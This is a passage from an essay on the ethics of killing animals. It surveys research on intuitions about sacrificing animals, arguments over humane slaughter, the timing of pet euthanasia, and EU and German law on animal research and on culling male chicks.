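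These rules allow McMahan to accept replaceability for some beings and not others. He thinks a woman whose fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and bad can have a good reason to end the pregnancy and conceive again. If so, at least some human beings are replaceable, and he thinks the same must be true of some premature babies. A person's much stronger interest in living would usually outweigh the reason to create someone else, but the reason to create a large enough number of happy people could outweigh that interest. McMahan relies on the rule against killing persons to prevent this. He admits that the rule might not hold in extreme conditions, but doubts they will ever arise.

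### What people think about sacrificing animals

Robert Nozick summed up a similar division in a slogan he didn't fully endorse, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". According to the slogan, we may harm an animal whenever the good to others outweighs the harm, but people have rights that forbid treating them this way. Kagan suspects that most of us would kill one rabbit to save five rabbits, but wouldn't kill one person to save five people.

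Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) tested this in ten studies with 4,662 participants, reported in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*. In one, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones to identify a vaccine. Depending on the version, the individuals were all humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

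The average rating was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs, with the other animals in between. About 65% of those who read about humans said the sacrifice would never be right, however many it saved. For animals, the figure ranged from 25% for pigs to 39% for squirrels. People were much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans. But ratings near the middle of the scale don't fit Nozick's slogan, which would make saving 100 pigs clearly right.

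Participants might have rated the animal cases higher because they cared more about saving the greater number or because they minded the killing less. To separate these explanations, Caviola and colleagues gave 113 people ten dilemmas about either humans or pigs. Harming a few would save more in half of the dilemmas, and would save fewer but bring a selfish gain, such as money, in the rest. From the two sets of answers, the researchers estimated that people were much less averse to harming pigs than humans, but that their concern for saving the greater number didn't differ significantly.

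Kahane and Caviola describe a more realistic test, in which 208 Oxford students were told about plans for painful medical experiments on 50 infants to help thousands of others. Half the students were told the infants were human, and the rest were told they were piglets. The students could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the research, which was fictional. They gave an average of 52p to protect the babies and 21p to protect the piglets.

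Kahane and Caviola conclude that people apply the same kind of moral rule to every species but give it less weight for animals, partly because they believe animals suffer less and are less intelligent. But the difference persisted even when the researchers described the animals as more intelligent and more capable of suffering than some humans, which suggests that species itself mattered. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* reports a similar pattern in its torture experiments. In one, participants considered killing worse compared with torture the more they thought the victim could think and plan, but they also gave extra weight to killing when the victim was human.

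One result makes it less clear that people think animals have rights. When Caviola and his co-authors asked about destroying ten paintings or chairs to save 100, the average rating was 5.83 out of 7, although paintings and chairs have no rights. Some of the reluctance to kill pigs may just be a dislike of destroying things. The wording also matters. When people had to answer yes or no to a short, abstract question, about 80% said it was right to kill ten pigs to save 100.

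In all of these dilemmas, the individuals who benefit already exist. Someone could approve of killing ten pigs to save 100 living ones and still deny that a farmer's plan to breed another pig justifies killing a healthy one.

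## Slaughter, euthanasia and animal research

Even if breeding another pig doesn't excuse killing a healthy one, a farmer can still argue that the killing does the pig little harm. How much harm it does depends partly on how much longer the pig could have lived. According to McMahan's figures, beef cattle live roughly a tenth of their natural lifespan and pigs about a thirtieth. Chickens can live for about eight years but die before they are one. Feeding these animals for longer makes no economic sense because they have already reached their full size.

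McMahan thinks that even if we heavily discount an animal's distant future, the pleasure it would get from its own meals over the next month might be worth more than the extra pleasure people get from eating meat instead of vegetables.

### Whether slaughter can be humane

People usually call slaughter humane if the animal doesn't suffer. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, requires for example that the animal die instantly or lose consciousness first, without pain or distress. *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* (Browning and Veit, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which a practice is humane only if it does little or no harm to an animal's welfare. Browning and Veit argue that even painless slaughter fails this test, because it deprives the animal of good experiences and so lowers its lifetime welfare.

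The argument that an early death is a loss of welfare doesn't depend on animals having a right to life. It is meant for people who think we may use animals as long as the animals fare well. Such people often judge welfare at a single moment and look mainly for suffering. If they also count pleasure and consider the whole life, they have to count an early death as a loss.

A farmer could reply that he never used "humane" in this strict sense. Browning and Veit accept that slaughter might be inhumane by their definition but still permissible, especially if preventing suffering matters more than providing pleasure. But the farmer can no longer claim that a painless death doesn't harm his animals.

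Browning and Veit also object that slaughter puts suffering at the end of life. They think suffering then is worse than the same suffering earlier, because nothing good can follow it. Someone who has a painful medical procedure can enjoy a favorite meal the next day, which partly makes up for the pain. Workers usually stun cattle with a bolt to the skull and pigs with an electric current, but stunning sometimes fails. Fish may suffocate on ice for hours, apparently conscious.

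This seems to count the same loss twice. Suppose a steer has 1,095 days at +1 and one terrible day at −50. Its life totals 1,045 whether the terrible day comes last or a year earlier, because good days offset it equally whether they come before or after. Dying that day does deprive the steer of later good days, but the argument about lost life already counts them.

A more serious objection is that many farm animals have no good days to lose. Some chickens grow so fast that their legs can hardly carry them, and some sows live in crates too narrow to turn around in. If their lives would only get worse, slaughter seems to benefit them. Browning and Veit reply that these animals' prospects are bad because of how people keep them. A dying animal can't have a good future anywhere, but animals rescued from farms can live well in sanctuaries.

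### What would have happened to Annie

The animal could have lived in a sanctuary, but was unlikely to. In *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, Solis imagines a cow called Annie, who lived pleasantly on a humane farm until her slaughter this morning. The deprivation account compares her life with the one she would have had in the nearest possible world where she didn't die this morning.

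Suppose Annie was three years old and each good day was worth +1 to her. This morning she lost whatever the rest of her life would have been worth.

| If Annie hadn't died this morning | Value of the rest of her life |
|---|---|
| A breakdown at the slaughterhouse delays her death by a week | +7 |
| She escapes and fares badly in the wild | −200 |
| A sanctuary looks after her until she is 30 | +9,855 |

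Solis considers the sanctuary unlikely because there are few sanctuaries, and typical humane farmers have neither the money nor the wish to keep cattle into old age. But slaughterhouses often have delays, and animals escape surprisingly often, so Annie's most likely alternatives were quite bad. The deprivation account therefore implies that slaughter did her little harm.

The size of the harm also depends on how we treat unlikely outcomes. If the nearest world is the one with the breakdown, Annie lost 7 points. If we instead average the three outcomes, weighted by their chances of 90%, 8% and 2%, she lost about 187 (6.3 − 16 + 197.1). The total is this high because of the 2% chance of a sanctuary, but it is still less than 2% of what she would have had there.

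Both methods imply that killing Annie harms her less the more determined the farmer is to kill her. If he would otherwise have killed her tomorrow, killing her today deprives her of only one day. The same would be true tomorrow if he would otherwise have killed her the day after. So killing her would not be very bad for her on any day, even though she could have lived another 27 years.

Solis finds it implausible that slaughter matters so little, and takes this as a possible reason to revise the deprivation account instead of accepting humane farming. Solis proposes four starting points for a new account, most of which make small changes to the old one.

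One possible change is to ask what the decision-maker could do rather than what he would otherwise do. The farmer can't cite his plan to kill Annie tomorrow as a reason why she loses nothing by dying today, because he could give up the plan. If keeping her for 27 years would ruin him, that may be a good excuse, but it doesn't make her loss any smaller. A slaughterhouse worker is in a different position if a colleague would kill Annie anyway, because refusing wouldn't extend her life.

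Another option is to judge the whole practice of humane farming. Without it, nobody would have bred Annie, so she seems to have gained three good years from it. Mund (2023), in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, considers the principle that an act is permissible if it belongs to a practice that makes the animal better off. Mund thinks this principle applies to humane slaughter but is false.

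Browning and Veit's example of a former ballerina supports Mund's conclusion. The ballerina has a daughter only so that the girl can continue the ballerina's career, which causes the girl a lot of pain. We can criticize the mother even though she wouldn't otherwise have had the child. McMahan made the same point about the farmer and his pig.

### The relationships that death destroys

In *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, Story (2023) thinks the trouble lies in relying on comparisons at all. He imagines that Taggert sneaks into John's house one night and smashes a precious vase. An hour later, Fred comes to smash it, finds it already broken and leaves. Even without Taggert, John would have lost the vase that night, so the comparison suggests that Taggert did him almost no harm. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because Taggert's act preempts Fred's.

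Story concludes that the destruction of something valuable can be bad for someone even if it was going to happen anyway. He applies this to the relationships between cattle:

1. Close relationships are valuable to people for their own sake, because they engage people's social abilities, suit their interests, and add variety and pleasure to their lives.
2. Relationships between cattle do the same for cattle, so they are valuable to cattle for their own sake.
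3. It is generally bad for a being when something that is valuable to it for its own sake is destroyed.
4. Death destroys a cow's relationships.
5. So death is bad for a cow that has such relationships, whether or not it would have lost them soon anyway.

There is good evidence that cattle form lasting bonds. They recognize familiar animals by their calls and choose particular partners to graze with, rest with and lick. Calves often stay attached for years to unrelated calves of the same age, and mothers still prefer the company of their grown offspring. Cattle also show distress when separated from their companions.

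Story argues that what is valuable for a creature depends on its way of life, so a cow's friendships can be valuable even if they consist of eating, resting and licking together, which would make a poor friendship for a person. He also thinks these relationships connect the parts of a cow's life over time. A cow wakes up to a calf she knows and looks for her usual companions, which suggests that she is more connected to her future than McMahan supposes.

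The third step is the most doubtful. Story allows exceptions, since nobody minds when wedding guests destroy a beautiful cake by eating it, and old friends may drift apart without anything bad happening. But he thinks death is different because it ends relationships before they have run their course. He adds that he couldn't make a dying friend's death less bad by vowing to end the friendship if the friend recovered.

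Hedonists will reject the argument because they think relationships are valuable only for the pleasure they bring. Story answers that they can still count the pleasures a cow loses when it dies. But if Annie had only a week left, she lost only a week of these pleasures. Likewise, if we count companionship itself as part of well-being, she lost only a week of it. To explain why Annie's death was very bad for her, Story needs his stronger claim that destroying a relationship is bad in itself.

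Story applies this claim to a cow with a terminal illness who would suffer for three months and then die. Putting her down now is good for her because it spares her the suffering, but bad for her because it destroys her relationships. He suspects that we can't always combine such facts into a single verdict. He doesn't think this should stop a vet from putting her down, since death will end her relationships in three months anyway.

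The same reasoning seems to apply to a slaughterhouse worker who can delay Annie's death by only a week. Story's argument is more useful for judging farming as a whole, because the likely alternatives don't cancel the harm it describes. Beef cattle often spend their early lives on open land in herds much like wild ones, so they have relationships to lose. Dairy farmers usually take calves away within hours of birth and may move cows between groups as their milk production changes.

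Other things being equal, this makes death less bad for dairy cows. Story points out that this isn't good news for them, since they lose less only because they had less to begin with. Some beef cattle may also lose their closest companions long before they die, because ranchers usually sell calves at six to ten months and cattle often change groups again on the way to slaughter.

### The right time to put an animal down

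With a sick pet, the question is usually whether death will come too early or too late. Cholbi (2017) argues in *The Euthanasia of Companion Animals* that debates about human euthanasia offer little help, because they are largely about consent and religious ideas about human life, neither of which applies to a dog. He bases the decision almost entirely on the animal's welfare, and argues that the right time to die is when further life would be neither a benefit nor a harm.

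His example is Ridge, a twelve-year-old dog with cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ridge has 40 days worth +1 each, then 60 days worth −3 each before the cancer kills him. If he dies of the cancer, the rest of his life is worth 40 − 180 = −140. If a vet puts him down today, it is worth 0. If the vet waits until the end of day 40, it is worth +40, so that is the best time to put him down.

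Cholbi describes the right time for euthanasia as the point when an animal has got the most out of its life, so we should compare dying now with dying painlessly at any later time, not just with a natural death. If Ridge's bad days came to −40 instead of −180, his remaining life would total 0, and death today would be no worse for him than a natural death. But a painless death after his 40 good days, before the bad ones began, would be better than either.

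The owner should also look beyond tomorrow and ask whether the total from today will be above zero at any later time. It will be for the dog with the broken leg, even though tomorrow is a bad day, but not for Ridge at the end of day 40, because every further day makes his life worse.

Suppose a surgeon could try to remove Ridge's tumor. The operation would cause 30 days at −4 and, if it worked, give him two good years worth 730 points. If it failed, the vet would put him down after the 30 days. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of the operation is 730p − 120. Without it, Ridge can have 40 good days and a painless death, so the operation is better only if p is above about 22%.

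For the dog with the broken leg, which has five good years ahead and would otherwise die today, a chance of success of about 7% would be enough. But if a failure of Ridge's operation went unnoticed for another month, adding another −120, the chance of success would have to be about 33%. A risky treatment is therefore easier to justify if the vet can soon tell whether it has worked and the owner is willing to stop if it hasn't.

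Owners also can't be sure when the good days will end. If a good day is worth +1 and a bad day −3, and Ridge can only get worse, keeping him alive for another day makes sense only while the chance of a bad day is below one in four. An owner who waits until she is sure he is suffering will probably have waited too long.

Cholbi acknowledges that nobody can identify the exact day for euthanasia and asks owners only to judge as well as they can. He warns that worries about money can lead them to act too soon, while love for the animal can lead them to act too late. Cholbi thinks an owner who keeps a suffering dog alive because she can't bear to lose him is using him for her own purposes.

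Deciding whether to euthanize a pet takes more than an estimate of its pain. A dog that can no longer play with other dogs may lose more than a cat that has to be alone. A stiff hip may ruin life for a cat that likes to roam but hardly bother one that prefers to sit on a lap. Cholbi therefore thinks the owner, who usually knows the animal best, should decide.

He also discusses an example from Tony Milligan. Two dogs have the same prognosis and the same pain, but one suffered years of cruelty before its rescue. Milligan thinks it would be crueler to let that dog suffer again. If the mistreated dog is more frightened by pain, its bad days should simply have lower scores. If its experiences from now on would be exactly like the other dog's, it is harder to see why the past cruelty should affect the decision.

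Cholbi concludes that putting a pet down is never optional, because it wrongs the animal before the right time and is a duty from then on. This is too strict if it means every owner must pay for any treatment that would postpone the right time. Cholbi accepts that owners may consider the cost, which can be enormous, and that they don't have to do everything possible to keep a pet alive. An owner who can't afford Ridge's operation may therefore do nothing wrong by refusing it, even if it would be best for Ridge.

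The problem of Annie's alternatives also arises in animal shelters. In 2014 the Humane Society of the United States estimated that American shelters put down 2.7 million animals a year. Cholbi argues that the right time to euthanize an animal comes earlier in a crowded, dirty shelter, because its life there stops being worth living sooner. Euthanizing it then may be the best a shelter worker can do when there is no more room. But a town that could afford a better shelter can't use the bad conditions to show that the animals lose nothing by dying.

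### Pain and death in the laboratory

Laws on animal research have to limit both pain and killing. The European Union's main rules are in *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which is still in force with later amendments. The directive covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. It defines a "procedure" as any scientific or educational use that may cause an animal at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a competently given injection.

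The European Union classifies each procedure as non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe. The class depends on the worst effects that an individual animal is likely to experience after researchers have done what they can to reduce them. *Severity Classification of Procedures*, an annex to the directive, includes procedures likely to cause short-term mild pain in the mild class. A non-recovery procedure takes place entirely under general anesthesia, from which the animal never wakes up.

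A researcher might anesthetize a healthy young rat, operate on it and kill it before it wakes. The rat feels little more than the injection, but it may lose two years of life. If death counted as a lasting harm, this would presumably be among the most severe procedures. Instead, it is classified separately, whether the rat had two years to live or two days.

The rules on using an animal more than once also give pain more weight than death. Researchers may normally reuse an animal only if its earlier procedures were mild or moderate and it has fully recovered. The next procedure may be mild, moderate or non-recovery, but not severe. A rat that has fully recovered from a mild experiment may therefore undergo an operation from which it will never wake, but not one that would cause it severe pain.

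Whether to reuse an animal in experiments depends partly on how bad death is for it. If a rat loses nothing by dying, it seems better to use a new rat each time, so that no rat suffers twice. But if researchers kill each rat after use and each would otherwise have had 300 good days, using one rat for two mild experiments could spare another rat a loss much greater than the suffering a second experiment causes. This assumes that the other rat already exists and would have a good home.

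The directive also restricts research on animals that feel no pain because they are anesthetized. Researchers must still use recognized alternatives to live animals and keep the number of animals as low as they can. According to the preamble, animals have "an intrinsic value which must be respected". But killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues doesn't count as a procedure, so it has no severity class, though it must still cause as little pain as possible.

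When an experiment would end in an animal's death, researchers should, where possible, look for earlier signs that the animal is dying and kill it then rather than let the illness run its course, much as the owner should act before Ridge's bad days begin. The directive also prohibits procedures likely to cause severe and long-lasting pain that nobody can relieve, though a safeguard clause allows exceptions. There is no similar limit on how many years of good life an experiment may take from an animal.

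### Reasonable cause in Germany

Germany's Animal Welfare Act prohibits causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without a reasonable cause, and makes it a crime to kill a vertebrate without one. In a judgment on killing male chicks, the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that killing an animal counts as harming it (*The killing of male chicks will only remain permissible for a transitional period*, 2019). The court noted that the act, unlike the laws of most other EU countries, protects an animal's life as well as its well-being.

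The case concerned male chicks from breeds that lay many eggs. They can't lay and don't put on much meat, so hatcheries killed them soon after they hatched, about 45 million in Germany in 2012. One hatchery that killed about 200,000 a year challenged an official order to stop. A lower court had accepted that hatcheries had reasonable cause to kill the chicks because raising them made no economic sense.

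The Federal Administrative Court disagreed. A reasonable cause must be a legitimate human interest that outweighs the animal's interests in the circumstances, and saving money on hens that lay more eggs was not enough. The court distinguished the chicks from animals that farmers raise for slaughter, because the hatchery knew from the start that it had no use for the males, and killing them as early as possible denied their lives any value of their own.

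The deprivation account can explain part of this distinction, since a day-old chick has more life ahead of it than a chicken that dies at six weeks. But if the hatchery had spared the male chicks, farmers would probably have raised them for meat, so the chicks might have gained only a few months. The court relied less on this lost time than on the industry's treatment of the chicks as worthless by-products of breeding hens.

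The hatchery still won. Methods for sexing chicks inside the egg seemed likely to be available soon, and the court thought it unreasonable to make hatcheries pay to raise millions of males and then change their methods again. It therefore found reasonable cause for the killing to continue for a transitional period. The German parliament's research service discussed the judgment in a briefing on a bill to end the practice (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2021). Parliament passed a ban in 2021, and it took effect in January 2022.

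Determining a chick's sex before it hatches lets hatcheries avoid killing male chicks, but it still destroys male embryos. If the embryo and the chick are the same animal, the deprivation account implies that the embryo loses slightly more life than the chick would. People who see the new method as a great improvement presumably think either that the egg does not yet contain an individual who could lose a life or that the embryo has only a very weak stake in its future. McMahan's account supports the second view.

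Wagenknecht, Eusemann and Schwedhelm explain that breeding animals for research regularly produces more than researchers need, and that in Germany killing the surplus animals also requires a reasonable cause. They describe this requirement as a peculiarity of German law within the EU. Killing a healthy surplus mouse is therefore not legal just because it is done painlessly.

### What happens after the experiment

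Because DeGrazia thinks death usually harms animals, he concludes that researchers should find a way to stop routinely killing them after experiments. He accepts McMahan's discount, which makes a mouse's death less bad than a person's, but this doesn't undermine his conclusion because the death still harms the mouse.

Suppose a mouse has recovered from a mild experiment and has 300 good days left. If its connection to its future fades as quickly as in the earlier example (τ = 100 days), those days are still worth about 95 points to it now. Killing it to free up a cage is justified only if the reason for doing so outweighs this loss. An animal in severe pain that nobody can relieve, by contrast, may have nothing good to lose.

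EU rules already allow some of what DeGrazia wants. Member states may let laboratories rehome animals or return them to a suitable habitat, if this is safe and the animals will fare well. The preamble mentions dogs and cats in particular because the public worries about them. But the case for sparing a healthy animal depends on what it would lose by dying, not on whether the public is fond of it.

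Finding homes for large numbers of mice and rats would be harder. If a laboratory has made no plans for them, the only alternative to killing them may be a crowded cage, and death may then deprive them of very little. Researchers can change this by including later care in the experiment's budget, or by using fewer animals if they can't afford to look after them all.
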